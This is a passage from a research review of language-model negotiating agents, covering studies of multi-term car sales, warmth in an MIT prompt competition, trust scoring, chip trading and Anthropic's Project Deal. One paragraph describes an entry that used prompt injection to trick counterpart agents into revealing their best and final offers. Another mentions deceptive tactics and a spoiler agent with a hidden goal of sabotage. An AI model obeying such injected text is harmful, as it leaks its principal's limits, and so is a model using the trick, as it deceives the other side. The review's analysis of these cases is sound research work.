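More recent results suggest that models have become stricter about staying within budget. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4 never exceeded its budget against a seller instructed to be stubborn, but it closed only about 7% of deals, whether or not it reasoned at length first. A buyer that can also offer quick payment or a convenient collection date has something to try before paying more or giving up, so these other terms can be useful even to someone who cares only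 about money.

### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested agents that had preferences beyond price. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. They had to settle the price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories.

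Each side's utility was a weighted sum, like Ana's formula, with weights drawn at random for every trial. The buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one. On features such as the interior, each side had one favourite option, and these sometimes matched. Price made up only 17% of the buyer's utility, while the features with a choice of options together made up more than half.

The agents' instructions sorted these preferences into three tiers: critical, important and flexible. Each agent was supposed to give up flexible items to win critical ones, and to give away nothing it wanted without getting something back. In some trials, one or both agents also received a similar list of the other side's preferences, with advice on using it as leverage. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination. In the table, 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is the value of the best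 contract a side could get.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's average | Seller's average | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When the seller learned what the buyer wanted, the buyer's average rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, so the knowledge didn't help the seller. The evidence that it helped the buyer is stronger than the evidence that it hurt the seller, because the buyer's rise is more than three times its margin of error, while the seller's fall is less than twice its own.

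The averages also appear to leave out negotiations that failed. If each failure counts as zero, the buyer's average is about the same whether or not the seller is informed (0.57 and 0.56), and the seller's drops from 0.39 to 0.31. But the failure rates varied between batches. In a second batch of trials in which neither side was informed, only 5% failed.

### Prices that follow the opening number

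Cosentino and colleagues found that, in the 123 trials in which the agents negotiated over a Sedan, the final price was only weakly related to how much each side cared about price. The final price was much more closely related to the first price named in the conversation.

The agents' instructions may explain some of this. An agent that reads "critical" beside the price can't tell whether price matters slightly more than the rest or outweighs everything else, so it can't adjust its demands to the exact weight. The researchers also didn't set the opening price at random. Doing so would show more directly how much the opening price affects the result.

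Other studies have similar findings. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared people with four leading models of 2025, found that people adapted to the situation and to what they could infer about the other side. The models anchored at the extremes of the range of possible deals, regardless of their bargaining power. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 as a seller opened at about three times its reservation price, then made large concessions and closed 96% of the possible deals. The other four models opened at about twice their reservation prices.

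The effect of an aggressive opening offer depends on the opponent. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max in 1,440 simulated supply negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. Against the other two models, Gemini 3 Pro captured 67% of the gain as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Against a copy of itself, it split the gain nearly evenly, because both copies opened aggressively. Qwen3-Max captured only 27% as a seller against the other models, and it was the seller in all three deals that left one side worse off than no deal would have. A firm that tests its agent only against copies of the same model could easily miss such a weakness.

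Ana's agent could make an anchor less harmful by attaching a price to each package of terms, which would make it harder for one number to settle the price regardless of the terms. It might offer the shop at 90 with the staff kept or at 105 without them, and drop the name in both cases. Ana values both offers at 105. The buyer would gain 14 from the first and 5 from the second, so it should choose to keep the staff. Neither side has to reveal its figures. None of these simulations tested this approach.

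### Terms given away for nothing

In the car experiment, when the buyer and seller preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases, depending on the feature. When sellers gave up their preferred model or interior, the final price was within $1,000, on average, of the price when buyers gave up theirs. Sellers therefore seem to have gotten little extra money in return, which could have justified the concession.

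A seller could have taken its compensation in some other form, such as a later delivery date. To look for this, Cosentino and colleagues used two measures of how an agent's offer changed from one turn to the next. The first measures concessions to the other side:

c = sum of max(0, d × Δ)

The sum covers every term on which the agent mentions the other side's wishes in its written reasoning. For each term, d is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of it and −1 if it believes the other side wants less, and Δ is the change in the agent's offer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moves the other way count as zero, so c measures how far the agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted.

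The second measures what the agent gained on its own top priorities at the same time:

g = average of sign(w) × Δ

Here w is the agent's own weight on each of those priorities, positive if the agent wants more of the term and negative if it wants less.

Suppose the seller's top two priorities are a high price and a low trade-in allowance, and it believes the buyer wants a lower price. The seller cuts the price by $3,000, a tenth of its price range, so c is 0.1. If it changes nothing else, g is the average of −0.1 and 0, or −0.05. If it also lowers the trade-in allowance by $2,000, a fifth of its allowance range, c is still 0.1, but g is the average of −0.1 and 0.2, or +0.05, because the seller gets something in return for the price cut.

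When agents made a concession, g was usually near zero or negative. When only one side knew the other's priorities, that side tended to get the least for its concessions. Sellers generally moved towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to withhold what they believed the seller wanted. So a list of the buyer's priorities mostly showed the seller what to give away.

The measures have some weaknesses. People often concede in one turn and expect the other side to concede in the next, but g counts only gains in the same offer. It also treats all of an agent's top priorities as equally important, so it can miss a good trade between a major priority and a minor one. The finding that sellers got no higher price for their concessions is more convincing, because it is based on the finished contracts.

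### Knowing what the other side wants

The agents noticed the other side's priorities. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers, whose instructions listed the seller's preferences, had passed 0.7 accuracy in their stated beliefs about the seller's five main preferences. Before anyone had made an offer, one informed buyer correctly wrote that the seller wanted a higher price, a Sedan and annual service, but this mainly shows that it had taken in the list, not that it could infer preferences. Agents without a list also did better than chance.

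Knowing each other's priorities improved the deals for the two sides together. In the second batch of trials, deals were on average 0.084 away from the nearest Pareto-efficient contract when neither side knew the other's priorities, and 0.053 away when both did. An agent can therefore use information to find a better contract and still fail to secure a fair share of the improvement for its principal.

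Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this with a template that required both agents, before each offer, to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two. The deals did not become more efficient. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the distance from the nearest efficient contract was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it, and failures rose from 13% to 20%.

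In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller's would have undone the increase the buyer wanted, and neither agent had planned for the other's reply.

The researchers repeated both experiments with DeepSeek-R1. An informed seller again helped the buyer, by 0.070, and the template again brought no clear gain in efficiency. Sellers were generous with both models, but DeepSeek-R1's buyers were accommodating too, so the buyers' tendency to hold back seems specific to Qwen3-235B.

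Some of that generosity may come from the set-up. The agents' instructions included the statement that "making a deal is important", and walking away was worth only as much to each side as its worst feasible contract. Almost any agreement was therefore better than leaving, so agents had little reason to hold out. The rules also required agents to list only the terms they had mentioned, and the rest were filled in from the other side's last offer. If a buyer asked for a luxury interior and the seller replied only about the price, the luxury interior stayed in the deal.

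The random preferences were also odd for a car dealer. For instance, a seller could do better if the buyer chose blue, whereas most real dealers let customers pick the colour and charge for any extra cost. A model that has learned how people sell cars may follow that custom instead of unusual instructions. This could affect Ana too, because most sellers of small shops don't mind what happens to the name.

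Separate software could catch some giveaways before they reach the contract. It would calculate each draft's value to Ana and stop the agent from accepting one worth less to her than the last, unless the agent could explain the change. If the agent dropped the name at an unchanged price, the value would fall by 8 and the software would flag it. The software would need figures for how much Ana values each term, which a list of priorities in three tiers wouldn't provide.

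### Newer models

Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 are from 2025, and later models negotiate better. *PieArena* (2026) tested agents on business-school cases and compared them with 167 negotiation sessions between people at an elite business school. The best agents performed at the level of MBA students. These cases also have fixed utilities, so they test how well an agent pursues preferences already written down for it.

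Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in November 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one game, two copies of the same model each held a stock of two goods and could swap them, without using money. Each agent knew what a unit of each good was worth to it, and each preferred the good that the other had plenty of. The researchers varied whether the agents also knew how the other side ranked the goods or the exact values it put on them. The table gives the average share of the largest possible joint gain that four of the models achieved across 90 versions of the game.

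| Model | Knew the other side's ranking | Knew its exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol found nearly all the available gains when given only a ranking. Exact values helped some models but hurt others, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which also did better with a ranking.

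The losses came with more of what Erdogan and colleagues call extractive offers, which raise the proposer's gain but reduce the other side's gain and the total. In one game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, agents that knew only their own values swapped one unit for one and achieved half of the possible gain. With rankings, they swapped two for two and achieved all of it. With exact values, one agent gave one unit and got two back, and the total fell to 75% of the possible gain. This game was not typical of Sonnet 5, which did better on average with exact values, but it shows how an agent can use precise information to take a larger share of a smaller total.

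Qwen3-235B mostly used its knowledge to accommodate the other side, while several newer models used theirs to take more. Ana's agent therefore has more reason to share the order of her priorities but not the figures.

This game doesn't show whether newer models would avoid price-only bargaining, because it has no price, only two goods and a swap that obviously suits both sides. A sale with ten terms gives an agent many more ways to lose track of what it has conceded, and a price gives it one prominent number to focus on. To settle the question, someone would have to run the car sale with late-2026 models, ideally with a different model on each side.

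Erdogan and colleagues also had agents bargain over the price of a single item, and this part of the study shows how a score can build in a preference that no principal has stated. The score is

4 × (v − p) × (p − c) ÷ (v − c)²

where v is the buyer's value, c is the seller's cost and p is the price. An equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. In negotiations of up to six messages, learning the exact values instead of only whether a deal was possible raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.71 to 0.83 and lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. If Ana sold the shop without the staff or the name, a price of 97.5 would score 1 and a price of 105 only 0.64, although she would be €7,500 better off. A seller who cares about fairness might agree with that ranking. One who wants as much as possible would not, and the agents' instructions were to maximise their own gains.

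### Preferences without a person

In all these simulations, as in the experiments that gave people score sheets, the researchers made up the preferences. If a seller agent gives up its preferred interior, its score drops, but no real principal loses something they wanted. The results can show that an agent failed to follow its instructions, but not how often people's own instructions would lead to the same failure or how much those people would mind.

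The preferences were also unusually easy to represent. In the car sale, the value of each term never depended on the others, so no buyer wanted a long warranty only with a truck. A contract could also record every term, and none stood for goodwill, a fair process or something the seller would refuse to sell. An agent could therefore do well on all ten and still treat the diaries as something to trade.

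Simulated agents receive their preferences before they start bargaining. In Anthropic's trial with books, agents represented real people. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because they didn't know enough about those people.

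## Simulated bargaining between language models over trust, fairness and moral commitments

Some simulations were designed to measure goodwill and fairness, which the simulated car sale left out. Very few have tested how an agent handles something its principal would refuse to sell.

### A competition that scored impressions

In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT held an online negotiation competition for AI agents. Each entrant wrote a prompt telling an agent how to negotiate. The preliminary round had 254 entrants and the final had 197, and they came from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the agents differed only in their prompts.

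In the preliminary round, the agents haggled over the price of a used table. In the final, they negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two contracts covered several issues, which allowed logrolling. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of just over 180,000 negotiations.

The organisers scored agents on how much they gained, how much the two sides gained together, how few messages they needed, and the counterpart's subjective value (how a negotiator feels afterwards about the deal and the negotiation). The counterpart was also a language model, so the last score came from a model's answers to the questionnaire that Curhan helped develop for people.

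GPT-4.5 then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and separately for dominance. One of the organisers rated a fifth of the prompts as a check and largely agreed with the model's ratings. The table shows how an agent's own result changed, on average, with 50 more points of warmth.

| Exercise | All negotiations | Only those that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
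| Table | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents scored less from each deal but did better overall because they reached more deals. In the rental exercise, 63% of negotiations succeeded. A deal was worth about 2,700 points to each side on average, and a failed negotiation was worth 500. At those rates, an agent that scored 90 points less per deal would still do better overall if it reached agreement three percentage points more often.

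Warm agents may have earned less per deal because they closed deals with tough counterparts that would have walked away from a colder agent. Those deals would lower their average even if they conceded no more than colder agents would to the same counterpart. The organisers also didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the variation in most outcomes, and never more than 4%.

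Two entries show why an agent's warmth is hard to interpret. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents walked away from it so often that it gained little. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned by listening "to get every drop of value you can". It did well at reaching deals, gaining value and making a good impression. If Ana asks for a warm agent because she wants the buyer treated kindly, she could get one that uses kindness to find out how much the buyer will pay.

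In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports Curhan's caveat that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it. Warmth would then bring few extra deals, so an agent designed only to get results would have the least reason to be kind to the people who most needed the deal. If Ana wanted courtesy in such cases, she would have to ask for it as an end in itself.

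After the preliminary round, entrants learned how their agents had compared with the others. The 157 people who entered both rounds then made their prompts less warm and more dominant on average, although warmth had been associated with better results in the preliminary round too.

### What an agent's satisfaction can stand for

Agents' ratings were between a quarter and half a point higher on the seven-point scale for every 50 points of warmth. Almost all of that difference came from warmer agents reaching more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, 50 more points of warmth raised the rating by at most 0.02 points.

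The agents gave nearly every deal the same rating, averaging about 5.6 or 5.7 in all four exercises. For the rental contract, the average across all negotiations, including failed ones, was 4.4, which implies that the failed ones averaged about 2.3. The score therefore mostly reflected whether the two sides had agreed, which the organisers already knew. In Curhan's earlier experiments with students, by contrast, two people who had both reached a deal could feel very differently about it.

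The organisers compared models' ratings with people's using transcripts from 228 cases in which a person had negotiated with another person or with an AI and then filled in the questionnaire. A model read each transcript and filled in the same questionnaire from the person's point of view, without seeing the person's answers. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.6, so the model's ratings accounted for about 30% of the variation in people's. If some of those negotiations failed, part of the correlation could arise simply because people and models both gave failed negotiations low ratings. Comparing only the successful negotiations would show whether a model can tell a pleasant deal from an unpleasant one.

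At best, an agent's rating is a rough forecast of how a person would have felt in its place. Before sending a message, Ana's agent could use a model to forecast roughly how the buyer would feel on reading it.

The rating is much weaker evidence about a relationship. The human questionnaire asks about trust and a foundation for future dealings because people remember how others treated them. The competition's agents met each counterpart without any memory of earlier rounds, and nothing they did later depended on their answers. Ana needs the goodwill of the buyer, who will be her landlord. But if the buyer's agent rates her agent at 6, the buyer may not have read any of the conversation.

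One of the best agents at claiming value, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, a trick in which a message contains text that looks like a system instruction. It told its counterparts to list three offers, from their opening to their best and final, and assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. Many complied. Its ratings from counterparts were among the lowest 12%, though that could reflect failed negotiations as well as the trick. Ana's agent might respond to the same trick by revealing that she would go down to €70,000 if the staff stay. Walsh notes that a person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate.

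These weaknesses may be smaller in current models. But a stronger model doesn't fix the problem with the ratings, because they still come from the buyer's agent rather than the buyer.

### Knowing whom to trust

Agents need some memory before they can have reputations. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had the same five agents negotiate 20 times in a row. In each game, a company bargained over its proposed project with parties such as a ministry and a local community. They had to settle five issues, such as budget and location, each with four options. The agents took turns proposing complete deals, and the first deal that four of the five accepted became the agreement. If no deal passed within 15 rounds, the game ended without an agreement.

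One of the five parties had the secret goal of making every game fail, and it disguised its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. Every game contained at least one deal that was good enough for all four honest parties, so they could always outvote the fifth, but only if all four agreed.

After each game, every agent gave each of the others a trust score from 0 to 1, starting from 0.5. The agents couldn't see transcripts of earlier games, so the scores were their only memory. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing them. In the first, the model counted good and bad behaviour and a standard statistical formula turned the counts into a score. In the second, the model followed a rubric of five measures, such as how often a party rejected proposals that most others accepted. In the third, the model chose its own criteria. The last two methods updated the score in the same way:

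new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × latest assessment

An agent that rated the spoiler 0.1 in each of the first two games would lower its trust from 0.5 to 0.38 and then to 0.30.

The main results are for two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents were good at finding the spoiler. In groups with two honest hard bargainers, they ranked it least trustworthy in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. But when agents received the scores without advice on how to use them, no method raised the agreement rate significantly above that of agents without scores.

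Sarker and colleagues reran the games with Grok to test whether the scores were too poor to help. They gave the agents the same trust scores as in the earlier games and added instructions on using them when proposing and voting. The table shows the share of games that ended in agreement in groups with one honest hard bargainer. Without trust scores, 45.5% of these games ended in agreement.

| How agents assessed trust | Scores alone | Same scores with instructions |
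|---|---|---|
| Statistical formula | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The instructions worked only when the scores carried real information. When every score stayed at 0.5, agents with the same instructions agreed in only 49.0% of games, and with random scores they agreed in 55.5%. In groups with two hard bargainers, the improvement from instructions was between 3.5 and 8 points and could have been due to chance. Gemini generally identified the spoiler well, but the instructions made no clear difference to how often it reached agreement.

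The agents' reasoning suggests why knowing whom to trust didn't help more. They knew who was sincere but still had to decide whether to settle. One agent trusted the proposer but rejected a deal worth 77 to it because it hoped for another worth 92. Others expected the spoiler to vote no and concluded that the deal would fail whatever they did, although their own votes could have saved it.

Recording that a buyer has kept earlier promises may not change what Ana's agent accepts. She could tell it how that record should affect the terms. For instance, it could accept a buyer's simple promise to keep the staff if the buyer has a good record, and otherwise insist on a financial penalty for breaking the promise.

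Scores like these also pose a risk to people who won't compromise. When Gemini used the rubric, only 27–30% of its votes on proposals from parties it distrusted were on the spoiler's proposals. Most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers. If Ana refused every offer for her mother's diaries, including ones that everybody else finds reasonable, she might look like a saboteur, because a single score doesn't show why she refused. The rubric also measures whether a party's votes fit its stated priorities, so Ana would probably score better if her agent announced at the start that the diaries weren't for sale.

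A high agreement rate does not always mean that both parties benefit. A version of GPT-5.4 Mini that answered without first reasoning at length reached agreement in 99.5% of games with no trust scores, but in 68% of those agreements, at least one party accepted a deal worth less to it than walking away.

### Generosity that nobody chose

An agent that accepts offers too readily can look fair-minded. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people, language models and conventional software in a chip-trading game like the one in *Choose Your Agent*. The study recruited 216 people in the United States. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colours, ranging from $0.10 to $1.00. The game lasted nine turns, and players kept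 the money they gained.

Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and what they call Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts with a range of possible values for each opponent, rules out those that don't fit the opponent's replies, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

The Bayesian agents achieved the largest total gains, reaching 74% of the maximum in the simplest version of the game. GPT-4o's gains were about the same as people's, and Gemini's were lower. Anyone who looked only at the totals might have concluded that GPT-4o negotiated like a person.

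People's offers clustered around one chip for one chip, and in a survey afterwards they often gave fairness and cooperation as reasons. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have lost them money. Other agents rarely rejected these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and many of their proposals were rejected.

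Trading one chip for one chip can split the gain unevenly. Suppose a green chip is worth $0.50 to both players, and a red chip is worth $0.90 to the first and $0.30 to the second. If the first player trades a green chip for a red one, the first gains $0.40 and the second gains $0.20. Players can't see each other's values, so people may have settled on one-for-one trades because counting chips was the only way they could check fairness. Giving five chips for one isn't always generous either, since a player who values the five at $0.10 each would gain by trading them for a chip worth $0.90. The proposals that lost the models money are better evidence that they gave too much.

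Qian and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Developers train models on cooperative conversations, which may reward them for avoiding friction. The models get little feedback on what they lose by conceding. They may also have learned to avoid lopsided outcomes and to use generous offers to secure agreement. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes, but none of them involves the wishes of the person the agent represents.

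That creates a problem when an agent negotiates for someone. Suppose Ana's agent sells the shop for €78,000 with the staff kept, so she gains €8,000 and the buyer gains €26,000. A price of €87,000 would have split the gains evenly. The buyer may think Ana was being generous, and she may think €78,000 was the most anyone would pay. Both would be wrong if the agent accepted €9,000 less than the even split only because its model tends to avoid refusing offers. If Ana had known she was giving away €9,000, she might have preferred to give it to the staff.

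The mistake could also affect later negotiations. If another program studied the sale to learn what Ana wants, it might conclude that she cares a lot about buyers' gains and concede even more next time. The buyer might expect the same generosity when they discuss the rent on her flat, and feel cheated when she bargains for herself.

An experiment could separate a principal's generosity from a model's. Researchers would give the same agent briefs from three sellers who are identical except that one wants to be generous to the buyer, one wants as much money as possible, and one states no preference. If all three sell at about 78, the generosity comes from the model. If the generous seller gets 78 and the one who wants the most money gets 95, the agent is at least responding to their briefs. The third seller's price would show the model's default, which is what most people would get.

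Repeating the test with several models would be just as important, because they don't all err in the same direction. Qian and colleagues' models made concessions, whereas those in *LLM Rationalis?* anchored at extremes. The same brief from Ana could therefore make her look soft with one model and greedy with another.

### Whether an agent should have fairness limits of its own

Developers could try to train away this agreeableness, but they would have to decide whether anything should replace it. Suppose an inexperienced buyer is about to offer 103 for the shop with the staff kept, when the most it should pay is 104. Ana has said nothing about fairness. Her agent could accept, or a built-in limit could stop it from taking nearly all of the gain.

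One argument against such a limit is that the agent owes its loyalty to Ana, and any money it declines would have been hers. She may also need the money more than the buyer does, which a comparison of gains in euros can't show. A developer who builds in an equal split also imposes one idea of fairness on clients who may not share it.

A limit on shares also has the same weakness as the fairness formulas, because a buyer can understate how much it values the shop. If the agent could take no more than 60% of the joint gain, a buyer who claimed to value the shop at 100 instead of 110 would lower the highest price the agent could accept from 90.4 to 84.4. If only some agents had such limits, buyers would learn to look for the sellers who used them.

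The first argument for limits is that delegation can remove restraints on how people bargain. If Ana were negotiating in person with a nervous first-time buyer, she might stop before she got to 103. When her agent negotiates for her, she may never learn that the buyer was nervous. In the die-rolling experiments, human agents refused to cheat far more often than language models did. Replacing human agents with software that has no scruples would remove a check on principals without anyone having decided to remove it. Qian and colleagues warn that agents built to optimise may take disproportionate shares and undermine people's sense that a negotiation was fair. The buyer didn't choose Ana's agent and cannot adjust its settings.

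Someone who defends loyalty could answer that the buyer should get a better agent, but if good agents are expensive, the people who most need protection would be the least able to afford it. Limits are also hard to defend, because if Ana can switch the limit off, it won't restrain the sellers it was meant for, and if she can't, her agent is no longer fully hers.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate limits on each side's share of the gain from limits on how agents behave. An agent doesn't need to know the buyer's gain to refrain from inventing a rival offer or tricking the buyer's agent into revealing its best price. *LLM Rationalis?* found that models occasionally used deceptive tactics, so limits on conduct would sometimes apply. An honest principal would also lose little from them. Ana has a legitimate claim to a good price that the buyer freely offers, but not to money that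 her agent could get only by fraud.

It therefore seems reasonable to build in limits on conduct. For how the gains are split, a default that Ana can see and change is easier to justify than a built-in limit. The agent might tell her before the negotiation that it will consult her if the buyer seems to be making a serious mistake. At 103, she would then decide whether to take the money. A hidden limit would have the same fault as trained agreeableness, because in both cases the developer gives up some of Ana's money without asking her.

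That still leaves cases where a buyer is desperate and a seller wants to take everything. Contract and consumer law deal with some of the worst. Whether an agent should refuse the rest depends on whether we see it more as a tool its owner answers for or as a professional with duties to others, and bargaining experiments can't settle that.

### Simulations of sacred values

Very little research has tested how language models handle taboo trade-offs. The most direct work is Chen's 2025 MIT thesis on negotiating bots with sacred and mundane interests. The bots traded ordinary interests well but oversimplified moral ones.

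An agent could oversimplify Ana's attachment to the diaries in two ways. It might betray her by treating them as one more item with a high price and selling them when someone offered enough. Or it might treat "not for sale" as the end of the matter and refuse to discuss a scan that she would gladly allow, which may lose her a good sale. A test that counts only whether the diaries stayed out of the contract would give full marks to an agent that made the second mistake.

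The simulations of trust and goodwill can't fill this gap. The MIT competition scored both of its contracts in points, so enough points on one issue could always make up for a loss on another. In Sarker and colleagues' simulation, each party likewise added up its scores for the five issues. Doing well in either would show that an agent can make trade-offs, but not whether it can tell when to refuse one.

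A better test would pair two briefs. In the first, Ana says she would like to keep the shop's name but would give it up for 8. In the second, she says the name isn't for sale. In both, the buyer offers 12 to drop the name. A good agent accepts the offer under the first brief and refuses it under the second. Both briefs are needed because an agent that accepts every such offer would pass with the first alone, and one that refuses every such offer would pass with the second alone.

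The buyer could then disguise the payment. It might offer 12 as "a contribution to moving costs" on condition that the old sign comes down, or raise the price in one message and remove the name in another. Someone who holds the name sacred would probably see these as the same offer, but a model that has learned only to refuse an explicit exchange might not. The buyer could also force a tragic trade-off by saying that it can keep the name or protect the diaries during the building work, but not both. Ana's agent should then ask her rather than choose by formula.

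Testing the buyer's agent is harder. Adding money to an offer for something people hold sacred can make them angrier, but a model playing the seller has nothing at stake and may just decline and carry on. If a developer trained a buyer's agent against such simulated sellers, the agent would learn that raising the bid is harmless, which is wrong for a seller like Ana.

Researchers could instruct the simulated seller to take offence, but they would then be measuring their own instructions. The questionnaire scores wouldn't help much, since the competition's agents gave almost every completed deal the same rating, and an insult that didn't end the talks would barely have shown up. Before trusting a simulated seller's anger, researchers would have to compare it with the reactions of people who hold something sacred and have just been offered money for it.

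## Agents that have traded for real people and firms

In a few cases, agents have traded for people who then had to hand over the goods. Unlike simulated sellers, these people could lose something if their agent made a bad deal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run two such markets among its staff. Several large companies also use software to negotiate with their suppliers.

### A market in employees' belongings

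For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office with things they wanted to get rid of. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them about what they hoped to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. Every agent had $100 to spend, and participants later received a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

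For a week, the agents posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack. They couldn't consult their users, which Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment. The experiment ran four separate markets with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants didn't learn which it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

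In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The table shows how Anthropic compared the two models.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | About two more per person with Opus |
| Price of the same item | Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher with Opus (not significant) |
| Fairness of each deal, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |
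| Ranking of everything bought and sold | 17 people preferred their Opus results, 11 their Haiku results |

The price differences were large, given that the median item across the four markets sold for $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other did not clearly prefer the deals Opus made for them.

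Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, so some may have noticed a lower price and not minded. Someone clearing out a cupboard might care more about a colleague using the old lamp than about another $3. The sample is also too small to settle the matter, since at least 20 of the 28 participants would have had to prefer Opus for the usual statistical test to find a significant difference. The study could have shown whether the money mattered to participants by asking how much they would pay to swap one set of results for the other.

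### Wishes that nobody scored

The price comparison assumes that every seller wanted as much money as possible. Mark, the participant who wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler, also said he wanted to help other people take up hobbies. He might not see it as a success if his agent got an extra $3 from a colleague, but the price comparison would count it as one.

Anthropic reports no results that measure whether Mark got his wish. Besides the measures in the table, 46% of people surveyed said they would pay for such a service, and participants said they were broadly satisfied with how their agents had represented them. Mark's satisfaction could reflect how he thought he had come across, but only his colleagues knew what they thought of him.

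The fairness ratings don't fill the gap. A rating of 1 meant that a deal was unfair to one party, 7 meant that it was unfair to the other, and 4 meant that it was fair to both. An average close to 4 is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because ratings above and below 4 cancel out. If participants had rated half the deals 2 and the other half 6, the average would still have been 4. The average distance from 4 would be a better measure of how fair the deals were.

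To test directly whether Mark got his wish, researchers could show his colleagues the messages his agent sent and ask what they thought of him. They would need the same ratings for people who had made no such request, to see whether the instruction had helped. They would also have to ask about Mark and his agent separately, because everyone knew Claude was writing the messages, and a colleague might have found the agent charming without crediting Mark.

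The recruitment also made it unlikely that anyone would have to refuse a sale on principle. People sold colleagues things they wanted to get rid of, and had a $100 budget from their employer. Ana's position with the diaries is very different. Anthropic was also testing its own product on its own staff, who may be more forgiving of Claude's mistakes than most people.

### Instructions about manner

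Other participants asked for the opposite of what Mark wanted, such as an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out everyone who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their goods were not significantly more likely to sell. The goods that did sell went for about $6 more, but these sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After accounting for the higher asking prices, the remaining difference of about $1 was not significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less.

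This is mildly encouraging for Mark, because courtesy probably cost little if being tough earned no extra money. But the comparison group combined people who had asked for friendliness with people who had said nothing about manner, so it can't show what friendliness cost. The estimates are also rough enough that aggressive buyers could have saved about $3 an item, a quarter of the median price. Anthropic notes some tension with *Agentic Interactions*, which found that how people prompted their agents did affect the results.

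The agents could follow instructions about style. A participant called Rowan asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept to it while selling Halloween art and a toy dog. When it tried to buy a bicycle, it titled its post "This Weary Cowboy's Last Hope" and told every potential seller that it had up to $100 to spend. One seller asked for about $75, the agent offered $55, and they settled on $65.

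The agent followed Rowan's instructions about style, but by playing a desperate character it revealed how badly it wanted a bicycle, which is awkward for a buyer. One conversation can't show whether this cost Rowan money, and the seller may already have known that everyone had the same budget. If Ana asks her agent to be open and warm with the buyer, she should also tell it not to disclose her lowest price.

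### The second snowboard and the borrowed dog

One agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned, which made the purchase pointless. It had judged his taste very well, but it had no information that he owned the board.

An additive formula leads to the same mistake, because it gives a snowboard the same value whether or not the user has one at home. The value of many things depends on what a person already owns, so an interview about wishes should also cover possessions. A short message to the user before the purchase would have been an even simpler safeguard, but Anthropic had barred the agent from consulting users.

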